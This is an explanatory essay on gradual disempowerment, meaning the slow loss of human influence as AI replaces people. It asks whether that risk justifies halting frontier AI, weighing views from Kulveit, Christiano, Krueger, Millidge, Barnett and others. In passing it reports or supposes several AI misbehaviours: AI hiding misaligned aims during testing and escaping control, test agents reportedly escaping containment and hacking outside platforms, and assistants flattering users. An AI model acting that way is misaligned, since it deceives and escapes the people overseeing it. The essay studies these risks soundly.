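# Gradual disempowerment as a reason to halt frontier AI development

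## What do gradual disempowerment and a halt on frontier AI mean?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any AI system seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that companies, governments and individuals will hand tasks over to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and that the combined effect could leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own affairs. Possible responses include halting the development of more capable AI, or continuing development but restricting what people may use AI for.

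Suppose a bank that lends to small businesses in one region buys access to an AI company's model. In the first year, loan officers use the model to summarise applications. In the second, it recommends a decision on each one, and the officers mostly sign off because they find that it is usually right. Then a rival bank starts giving answers within a minute, and borrowers move to it. The first bank lets its model approve loans on its own, at first up to a limit and later without one. No person in the region now decides which businesses get credit, even though nobody at either bank wanted to give up control over lending and the model did only what the bank asked.

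Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to treat them tolerably to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues call the tendency to serve people because of this dependence "implicit alignment". They add that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

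Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. The region's residents may enjoy cheap credit and a good income from dividends or public transfers, but have no say over where the money goes. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares about living standards but little about who makes the decisions will find only the absolute kind frightening.

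In the usual account of a sudden takeover, by contrast, a highly capable AI system has aims that its developers did not intend, hides them during testing, and then acts, alone or with copies of itself, to escape human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the bank example, the model would suddenly stop following instructions and divert the deposits. Engineers can at least try to prevent this by making each model do what its developers intend, which the field calls alignment. Gradual disempowerment would remain possible even if they succeeded, because the model that took over the bank's lending was following instructions all along.

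### The idea before 2025

Kulveit and colleagues trace the worry back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 listed the slow erosion of human potential or values through evolutionary development as an existential risk. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described how groups of automated corporations might form self-sufficient sectors of the economy.

*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the slow version more fully. Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly but badly for others. Police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and an adviser can raise a client's wealth on paper more easily than the client's real control over resources. As machine learning makes trial and error more powerful, he expects such measures to diverge from what people wanted and ordinary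 human deliberation to matter less and less. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. The second half of the post, "going out with a bang", describes AI systems that seek influence and, during some crisis, stop cooperating more or less at once.

Christiano's whimper scenario is a precursor of gradual disempowerment, but the claims differ slightly. He described a world that has failed to make AI systems try to do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people can lose influence even where each system follows its instructions. Christiano also did not expect the slow phase to last. When the researcher Carl Shulman pressed him in the comments, he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps after about a year, and conceded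 that the first half of his post was misleading about this. He had focused on the slow phase because he saw it as the last period in which people could still have done something.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies society-wide AI risks by who is accountable for them, puts competition between firms at the centre. Its story of the "production web" begins with software that helps managers run a company and soon manages the staff directly. Companies that keep human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, and most of them fail. Fully automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing start trading with one another, since fast firms prefer to deal with other fast firms, and eventually they can operate without input from anyone outside. They then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and in the story they deplete farmland, drinking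 water and the oxygen in the air. The story bears directly on a halt because the people in it never manage to agree on when, or how much, to slow the technology down.

Kasirzadeh contrasts an accumulative hypothesis with the decisive one. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs build up and interact. They weaken institutions until a further shock, which a healthier society might have survived, causes a collapse with no recovery. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar build-up, but in their account society may keep running smoothly, with growing output and efficient public services, while no longer being run for people's benefit.

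In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues added an account that covers culture and the state as well as the economy, and that does not depend on AI disobeying people or on a final shock. A version came out that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. All of these writers reason from incentives, history and invented scenarios, and none of them measures a loss of influence that AI has already caused. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour has taken about 60% of US output for over a century and that consumer spending has been fairly stable at about 70%, but these describe the dependence on people that they fear will be lost.

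### Where policy can act

Between a piece of silicon and an approved loan lie four stages, and a government or a company can intervene at any of them.

The earliest point at which a halt could apply is the making of chips. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need large numbers of specialised processors, and developers can use much the same processors to build a model and to run it. A cap on chips would therefore eventually limit both the building of new models and the use of existing ones, including the bank's.

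Training is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Later rounds include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. The AI company does all of this without the bank's involvement.

Deployment means making a model available to customers or inside the company that built it. Each use requires inference, the computation that runs a finished model, so a bank that uses a model on loan applications pays a little for each one. Internal use can begin well before customers get access, and policy can treat the two separately. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to assess risks before each new training run,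 before internal use and before commercial release.

The last stage is delegation, which means letting an AI system make decisions or do work that a person used to handle. The bank chooses whether to delegate, and the AI company may not even know. Delegation can also be less visible than outright replacement. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, describes three forms that could also occur at the bank. The loan officers may lose their role in the decision altogether. The model may get a vote alongside them. Or it may only select which applications and terms they see, so that people still decide, but only among the options it selected. A rule that a human must approve every loan would forbid the first arrangement but allow the third. Boudreaux would watch trends, such as how often people override an AI recommendation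 and how much time they have to decide, instead of single handovers.

Delegation to AI can continue long after training has stopped. In its first year, the bank used its model for summaries, though the model could perhaps already have recommended decisions. The adoption gap is the difference between what existing AI could do and what people have given it to do. Where that gap is wide, the bank and its rivals can delegate much more without any new models.

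### Halt, pause, pacing and limits on use

People use the words for slowing AI loosely, and much confusion goes away once each word has a stage attached to it.

A training pause stops the training of more capable models until a set date or until a condition is met. Existing models stay in use unless the terms rule that out. In 2023, according to The Indian Express, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. During such a pause, the bank keeps its model and may give it more to do.

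A halt stops the development of more capable models, either indefinitely or until the world has met some demanding condition. It also applies to training, and governments may control chips to enforce it. Under a halt, the bank may never get its next model, whereas a pause would only delay it.

Pacing slows the rise in frontier capability without stopping it, so the bank still gets better models, but later. Amodei, who popularized the term in September 2026, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pacing applies mainly to training, though he also mentions limits on a company's internal use of AI to improve AI.

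Limits on use are rules on where people may deploy AI and what they may delegate to it, regardless of what models anyone is training. Kulveit and colleagues give mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI ownership of assets as examples. If human oversight were mandatory for bank loans, a laboratory could still develop a far better model, but a person at the bank would have to answer for each loan.

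People do not always describe real measures in the terms defined here. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He presented this as pacing and, in the same essay, called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) called it a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. By the definitions here it was a small, partial training pause, because it covered only the pretraining of one model at one company, and UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued.

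### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the open letter in 2023. In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to pace frontier development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

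Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down, however, were early signs of AI systems helping to build their successors and an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped containment and hacked outside platforms. Both are worries about AI that people can no longer control, which is a different kind of problem from a bank whose model does exactly what it should.

In February 2025 the technology site The Decoder covered the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Study warns*, presenting gradual disempowerment as a lesser-known risk. By late 2026 a general news outlet, CBS News, was treating it as a danger in its own right. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains it through an imaginary hammer manufacturer who has to replace the staff with robots because a competitor has done so. An OpenAI employee, writing for himself, also discusses the problem in Hyperdimensional's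 *The Silent Consensus*. He objects to what he sees as a widespread and mostly unspoken assumption that people will give up their primacy through a series of individually sensible decisions to delegate.

The executives want to slow training mainly because they fear losing control of the machines. Gradual disempowerment arises from ordinary use, and it is far from obvious that slowing training would address it. Does gradual disempowerment by itself imply a halt? And would a halt slow it if the bank and everyone else kept the models they already have?

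## How could people lose influence without any AI seizing it?

Whether a halt would help depends on whether each link in the argument needs more capable AI or only wider use of the AI that people already have. The managers of the regional bank may have handed lending over to a single model that never changed, because they came to trust it and their rival got faster. Stopping all training on the first day would then have made no difference. But if each step had to wait for a better model, a halt would have kept the loan officers in charge.

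### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems respond to what people do, and they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side both deliberately and through implicit alignment.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
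4. Some incentives already reward results that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively and so make the results worse.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use economic power to shape regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings it more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

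The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions will serve people less if they need them less. This is nearly true by definition for implicit alignment, in which institutions serve people because they need them. It is less obvious for voting, since people who lose their jobs can still vote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the paper but thinks its claims are too mild, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that votes count partly because of what people can do when governments ignore them. They can strike or rebel, and governments need them to work. If AI does the work, those threats weaken and governments can more easily ignore voters.

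The claim about bad incentives does not depend on AI gaining new capabilities. A bank may earn most from borrowers who never quite pay off their debts. Its loan officers know this, but some of them live next door to the borrowers and hold back from taking advantage of them, which a model told to maximise profit would not do.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition to explain why people would hand over so much to AI, but none of the six claims covers this. Mowshowitz proposes adding a seventh, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without direct human control because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. Suppose two banks have equally good models. The first bank's managers tell their model to make the bank as strong as it can, while the second's add the condition that the staff must stay in charge. If that condition makes the second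 bank less efficient, it will be at a disadvantage against the first.

Nobody has measured how much companies lose by requiring human sign-off. If sign-off delays a loan by an hour, a bank that insists on it may do fine, especially if some borrowers like dealing with a person. If it takes a week and makes the decisions worse, the bank probably won't last. The cost grows as models improve relative to the people checking them, so better AI strengthens the pressure to delegate. Even if models stopped improving, the pressure would continue while managers were still learning how much they could safely delegate.

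### The economy

Labour receives 60% of US output, and consumer spending accounts for 70% of it. The two are linked because wages pay for much of what households buy. When a firm replaces its staff with AI, it saves on wages and the workers have less to spend, but they bought mostly from other firms, so it loses few sales of its own. When most firms do the same, households have much less to spend.

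If AI replaced most workers, most people would lose the influence that comes from being able to refuse to do a job. They would also lose influence as customers, because firms make what buyers pay for, and production would shift towards what capital owners, other firms and governments want. Total spending need not fall, since owners might invest the saved wages in data centres and power stations, and output might grow faster than ever.

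Workers replaced by earlier machines mostly found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it could compete with people across nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. One of their diagrams shows how wages might rise at first as automation advances, then collapse before machines can do everything.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a loan involves ten one-hour tasks, and 100 people do all of them, completing ten loans an hour. When a model takes over five of the tasks, the same people can complete 20 loans an hour, so each hour of their time is worth more, provided enough borrowers want loans. When it takes over nine, they could in principle complete 100. But suppose the bank's computers can only do the nine tasks for 50 loans an hour. About half the staff are then left with only tasks the model can also do, so they have to compete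 with it on price. Since any of them could replace a colleague on the tenth task, everyone's wage falls towards the cost of running the model, even though the tenth task still needs a person.

If wages can behave like this, good pay in the early years is weak evidence that workers are safe. Training determines how many of the ten tasks the model can do, but the bank decides how many to give it. If the model could do nine from the beginning, wages would rise and then fall just from the bank reorganising its work. If no available model could do more than five, wages would not collapse on the same computers, however widely banks used AI. Wider use is therefore enough to replace people in work that models already do well, but replacing nearly all labour, including physical labour, needs AI and robots that can do the remaining tasks.

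If dividends or public payments replaced the lost wages, the disempowerment would be only relative, at least at first. People may lose the ability to change course long before it becomes absolute. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away, and that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away because robotics is hard. These are one person's guesses, but the order of events is plausible, and it means that people could lose control for good while most of them were getting richer.

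### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Ideas, stories and habits compete for attention, and the ones that people pass on survive. So far every idea has needed human carriers, which limits how harmful it can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have a handful. This limit is loose, since ideas that got millions of people killed have spread widely for a time, but every culture has still needed living people who work.

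AI could remove even this loose limit. If AI systems write much of what circulates, choose who sees it and respond to one another's output, an idea could keep spreading while the people exposed to it did badly. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, is sceptical about most of the paper but accepts this point, and even grants that a movement in favour of human extinction would no longer defeat itself by destroying its own workforce.

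The same critic doubts that such a movement would win, because people would still be the audience. They have a strong instinct not to die, and if they still have most of the money, they will pay for culture they like. People who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. This correction works well for obvious harms such as a ruinous addiction, but less well for a slow loss of influence that everybody suffers together, because nobody is left unharmed for others to imitate.

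People can become attached to even simple machines. Jedlička, whose wider criticism of the paper is discussed below, describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues of children who had robots at home. The robots could not speak, but within days the children had bonded with them and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. The study did not examine political influence, and long-term evidence is lacking. But it suggests that AI can enter close relationships just by being used more widely, as it can take over the writing and selecting of content. AI systems would have to be far more capable to sustain a culture without any people, since they would need to maintain their own power supply.

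### The state

Governments depend on citizens for money, force and administration. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. One that relies on soldiers and police has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Its officials can also delay, leak or resign. Mowshowitz points out that even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to produce and fight.

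Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when the tie between a government and its citizens is weak. These states get most of their income from oil or another resource instead of from taxes. Such a government can fund public jobs, subsidies and police without asking citizens for much, so it has less reason to listen to them. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens a high standard of living and very little say, which is close to relative disempowerment as the paper defines it. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, other governments might be in a similar position.

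The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so the source of a government's money does not settle how it behaves. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army, and AI might take over those jobs too. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax, and those people voted like everyone else. He thinks a government listens to its people mainly because it needs them to keep working and fears what they might do if it stopped listening.

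If he is right, the use of force matters more than the tax base. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with AI-run security to be able to contain a revolt. AI could take over surveillance and paperwork just by being used more widely, since much of that work consists of reading, sorting and flagging. Replacing soldiers who might refuse orders requires machines that can act reliably in the physical world, and more capable AI would make a large difference there. Citizens may therefore lose influence over the civil service some time before they lose it over the army.

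### How one loss leads to another

People can now use one system to repair another. When employers treat workers badly, parliament can pass a labour law, and when a government performs badly, newspapers can criticise it and voters can remove it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI weakens people's position in all the systems at once, each repair places a heavier burden, which they call a shifted burden, on a system that is itself getting weaker.

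Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose the bank and thousands of other firms let most of their staff go, and parliament taxes the profits and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody goes hungry, but people who used to get their income from many competing employers now depend on the state alone, and the state no longer needs their taxes or, increasingly, their work. Meanwhile, the firms that pay the tax have a strong incentive to lobby for a lower one, and the money to do it.

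Pensions are a reason to doubt that people would lose influence once their work was no longer needed. Retired people do not work or serve in the army, and many depend on the state for most of their income, yet democratic governments treat them rather well. They vote in large numbers, but they also have working children, and the people who pay for their pensions expect to draw one later. In a country where hardly anybody worked, people would have to protect their payments by voting, without that support from workers. This might work for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues have shown how the protection might fail, but not that it would.

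Once AI generates a large share of national income, this loop can continue through money, law and lobbying without further technical progress. How large that share could get with existing models is uncertain. The paper attributes the danger to "incremental improvements" in AI. Its end state, in which people everywhere have permanently lost influence, assumes machines that can replace them in almost every role. People could therefore start to lose influence as existing AI is used more widely, though the loss might not become complete without better AI.

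### Would obedient AI warn its users?

The critic on the Alignment Forum finds it hard to believe that everyone would lose control to AI systems that follow instructions. If engineers have solved alignment, anyone important can ask a truthful and very capable assistant where events are heading. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China, and the critic doubts they would compete so hard that they all lose power when an assistant could warn them that this was about to happen.

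The critic compares the players' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. If the same few players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing, and restraint can become the sensible choice. AI might also help them check on one another. The critic guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

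Good advice helps when people don't understand their situation, but the manager of the regional bank could see that she was giving up control over lending. She did it because she would otherwise have lost her borrowers. An AI adviser could recommend that all banks agree to a common rule, but it could not make the others sign. The critic answers that governments can regulate companies and that only a few states lead in AI. That is fairly convincing about the people at the very top, but less convincing about a thousand firms in forty countries.

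People may also prefer not to hear the warning. The critic tries to build the strongest version of the paper's argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 companies develop frontier AI and hundreds of others adapt it for particular markets. Users like assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell those. An outlook develops that accepts AI spending resources on its own aims. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they start fewer AI companies because they dislike the industry, so their share of the economy shrinks. No one hides the truth from the majority, but they prefer to use other assistants.

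The critic's larger concession is that once states and firms stop needing most people's work, power could drift to a small number of owners, executives and officials without any of them plotting to take it. The critic objects only to the further claim that these few would lose it too. Whether the few keep power makes little difference to the bank's borrowers, who have no say in either case, but it matters for the diagnosis. If a few people remain in charge, they could still reverse the process, and the difficulty is that they may not want to.

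The critic also does not accept that handing over decisions is always a loss, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that well-aligned AI might govern better. Someone who cares only about results should take this argument seriously, but anyone who thinks people ought to direct their own affairs will at least want to know whether people could take the decisions back.

The critic also argues that if the process is slow, people can deal with problems as they appear, with help from millions of AI researchers working more than a hundred times faster than humans. Mowshowitz agrees that asking aligned AI for a solution could work as a fallback, but he worries that people will take irreversible steps before anyone asks, such as making very capable models available to everybody. Such help also depends on more capable AI, so a halt would delay it along with AI that is better at replacing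 workers.

### Can people keep power by owning the machines?

The critic on the Alignment Forum argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all national income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, people could make more copies of them until the wage barely covered the cost of running one, or governments could tax the wage at more than 50%. Competition would not force owners to give up their property either, because an owner can let an AI system run the business without supervision and still keep the profits.

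The economist Tyler Cowen adds in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that ownership may be widely spread. People were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply, so he sees no reason why the future should not be fairly decentralised, with plenty of human owners and checks and balances between them. He finds no real argument in the paper that AI systems would collude against humans, and he expects American and Chinese systems to collude very little with each other. Mowshowitz replies that the paper never claims AI systems would collude. It describes systems that compete with each other on behalf of owners who have each decided that supervising them costs too much. Mowshowitz expects this competition to be fiercest in a decentralised world like Cowen's, where everyone has a capable AI.

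Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, answered the ownership argument before the paper came out, using the example of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, so they were in the best position to make the huge investments that the new factories and railways needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or worse. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin and adds that monarchs who once owned everything became figureheads.

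Millidge gives several reasons why owning land did not guarantee ownership of the new industrial capital. Land stopped being the most important kind of capital. Growth came largely from new firms, which an investor who holds shares in every established company misses. Landowners also could not tell what a factory site was worth to an industrialist, so they charged too little rent, and industrialists kept and reinvested the difference. AI agents that did business for themselves could build up wealth in the same way.

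People could gradually lose relative power, even while getting richer, if some of the new wealth from each round of growth went to independent AI agents. In Millidge's simplified model, if human owners capture 99% of new wealth each round, the human share after *n* rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below half after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners have in fact captured less than half of new value. If human owners captured exactly half, their share would fall to an eighth after three rounds. In the 99% case, human wealth still grows in any round in which the economy expands by more than about 1%. Millidge therefore expects living standards to rise while people's relative power falls steeply, over decades or even centuries.

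Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its account of history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A more serious objection was that aristocrats lost out to people with interests of their own, while AI might be truly loyal to its owners. The commenter compared such loyalty to a fixed share of all 19th-century industrialists and workers devoting themselves to enriching the aristocracy. If AI were that loyal, its owners would lose little of their wealth to others.

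This seems right to me about wealth, and Millidge himself says there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that work for themselves. He concludes that humanity must prevent self-sustaining populations of them, and that this does not require stopping or pausing all AI. But he also points out that shareholders have never had much control over the companies they own, because managers know more and pay closer attention. That problem remains even if AI never owns anything. The bank's shareholders may collect all of its profit without knowing why it lends to one town and not the next. Most people own few shares or none, so they would get little or none of the profit either.

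Absentee ownership of this kind can spread with existing models, because owners only have to stop checking. AI agents that run businesses for years and accumulate their own property would have to be able to pursue a goal reliably for that long.

### Would people let it happen?

People notice when they lose things, and they have often fought back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe almost without opposition. He argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the social mechanisms that might slow or reverse the process.

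Jedlička argues that people act on what they believe a technology means for them, and that these beliefs can create political movements well before the technology has had its full effect. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the Luddites did, because many of them are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. Psychologists have also found that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom tend to want it back, a response called reactance.

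Jedlička expects AI to affect the European Union, which has labour protections and stricter AI law, differently from the United States or from China, where the Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate. For a loss of influence to be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, it would have to happen despite all of these institutions. People might lose influence in some countries but not in others.

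Kulveit and colleagues can partly answer this criticism. Their account does include a social mechanism, in which people have bargaining power because institutions need them, and they predict that resistance will weaken as that need declines. They also expect competition to punish a country or firm that holds out. Jedlička's stronger criticism is that they do not work out how conflicts would unfold along the way. A general strike in year three, for example, could change what happens in year ten, and the paper gives no way to estimate how likely such a strike is.

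Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the prospect of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, and he thinks they might even stop it. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it frightened people into acting. He does not claim that resistance will succeed, and he gives no probabilities. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks, and that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment the paper describes.

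Workers' power to resist would depend a lot on when they acted. Hollywood writers had leverage when they went on strike in 2023 because the studios still needed scripts. Workers whom AI has already replaced can march, vote and break things, but they can't put pressure on employers by refusing to work.

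## How does the argument from gradual disempowerment to a halt run?

The argument for a halt is roughly that if workers can bargain only while employers need them, people who want to stop AI should do so before that need disappears. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. David Krueger, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2025 paper, comes closest.

Krueger helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024, partly because he thought safety testing was too immature to deal with the risk. He has since founded Evitable, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In April and June 2026 he explained his position to Henri Mattila, a sceptic about both AI doom and government intervention, for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current course. He wants governments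 to get rid of the giant AI data centres, the recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for making them, while leaving consumer electronics alone. People could then work out the technical and social questions properly before anyone built advanced AI again.

### What Krueger's case rests on

Krueger wants to stop AI now instead of waiting for clearer signs of danger, and most of his reasons concern sudden jumps in capability. Researchers might discover a learning method far better than today's, and a system that needed a lot of help one month could be beyond anyone's control soon afterwards. AI agents might become good at acquiring energy and other resources and use them to speed up AI research and their own growth. And nobody knows which abilities would be dangerous, much as a weak chess player knows that a grandmaster will win but can't say how. These reasons offer little support for a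 halt to someone who worries only about gradual disempowerment, as in the example of the regional bank and its loans.

His other reasons do rest on gradual erosion. He argues that with every day of waiting, AI companies get richer, more data centres go up, and society depends more on AI. He fears that eventually no person or institution will be able to stop it. He also expects that the United States, China and then everyone else would need a long time to agree on how to stop, which is a reason to start early whichever danger is the concern.

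Krueger came closest to arguing from gradual disempowerment alone when Mattila asked whether governments could instead require a person to stay in the loop, for example by forbidding AI systems to control money. Krueger answered that AI is software that people can run on their own computers, so enforcing such a rule would take unprecedented surveillance. He saw three options. Governments could let people use AI as they liked and hope for the best. They could monitor what everyone did with every computer, which he considers dangerous and likely to fail. He recommends the third option, which is to remove advanced AI and the means of producing it. This argument doesn't depend on any machine rebelling, although he was answering a question about AI that nobody knows how to align.

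In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post written about a year after the paper, Krueger places gradual disempowerment on a spectrum with scenarios in which an AI system suddenly seizes power. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition makes people hand over power and race recklessly towards superintelligence at the same time, until a system that nobody controls emerges. The post does not itself call for a halt.

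Other advocates of a pause also list gradual disempowerment among several dangers. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) names eight groups of problems that would remain even if engineers solved alignment, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems, coups and permanent mass unemployment. A pause would buy time for all of them at once. If humanity had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem in time, it would have only about a 17% chance of solving all eight. This is a good reason to prefer a remedy that helps with all of them, but it gives little support to a halt for the sake of gradual disempowerment alone, because someone who accepts only that danger would put the chance of success at 80%.

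The same essay observes that research agendas on these problems rarely consider a pause, even to reject it. A commenter finds it confusing that there is little overlap between the people who discuss these problems and the people who support a pause.

The 2025 paper mostly fits this pattern. In the ICML version, Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and for governance that addresses the slow erosion of human influence. Kulveit does not appear to have taken a public position on pausing. Duvenaud told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that politicians would promise to protect jobs but would have no workable way of slowing automation. The show notes of a later interview, Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, mention forecasting and governance as needs. Neither amounts to a view on a halt, and Krueger's call for one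 is not evidence that the other five authors support it.

### The argument step by step

An argument that used only gradual disempowerment, and left out the fear of sudden jumps, could run like this:

1. If people lost their influence over economies, culture and states, the loss would be catastrophic and nobody could reverse it.
2. People will lose that influence completely only if machines can outcompete them at almost everything.
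3. Limits on how people use such machines would not last, because competition would wear them down.
4. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so governments can police training more easily than use.
5. The longer governments wait, the less able they will be to stop the training.
6. Governments should therefore stop the training of more capable models now.

Someone who accepted everything except the claim about waiting would still have a reason to stop training at some point before machines could outcompete people at almost everything. That point could come next year or in 20 years. The case for stopping now depends almost entirely on whether the power to stop is already declining.

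### Would the loss be bad?

On 30 January 2025, the day Kulveit and colleagues' paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked in the comments whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. Like Millidge, he cited the aristocrats who lost their dominance in the Industrial Revolution, but he drew the opposite conclusion, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse than before and nearly everyone else gained. He argued that if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, an impartial observer should care about them too, and should no more resent their growing power than parents resent children who grow up and pursue their own goals. His condition was that the change happen peacefully and lawfully.

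Barnett had already argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that favouring human values over those of AI is largely arbitrary, since many people also have values that he strongly rejects. In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that the word "disempowerment" could cover a world in which people received less than 1% of income but lived very well. His objection therefore applies mainly to relative disempowerment, not to a world in which people can't afford food.

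Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, as pensioners do now. Turner doubted that human law could bind a superintelligence, just as a law passed by chimpanzees could not have kept people out of their forest. Barnett answered such doubts by arguing that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people live safely under the law. This is a fair point, but the rest of society is made up of people who each need the same protection, and it is unclear whether AI systems would need laws that also protected humans.

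To work through Turner's question about investment returns, suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems own 1%. People earn 5% a year on theirs, AI systems earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After about 99 years each side owns half, and human wealth is about 125 times what it was at the start. Barnett might say that nobody has been harmed, while Turner might say that the human share is still falling and will soon be negligible. People could close the gap in returns by letting AI manage their investments, but they would then give up control over investment decisions.

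Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a good future would probably involve handing most decisions over to AI, provided that people who looked into how AI was running things would approve. He objects to letting competition decide the outcome. Sight and memory will survive in any future because they are useful to whoever is around, but children's laughter, family farms and particular languages may not be competitive. If people eventually concluded that AI civilisation deserved the future, they could still choose to create it, so he sees no reason to give up the choice beforehand.

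Wiblin pressed Duvenaud with a harder case, in which someone believes that AI systems will have feelings and that humans who stay in charge will exploit them indefinitely. That person could reasonably want humans to lose power. Duvenaud replied that AI systems competing with one another might exploit other AI systems just as badly. His reply shows that a handover might not help, but it doesn't show that human rule would be better.

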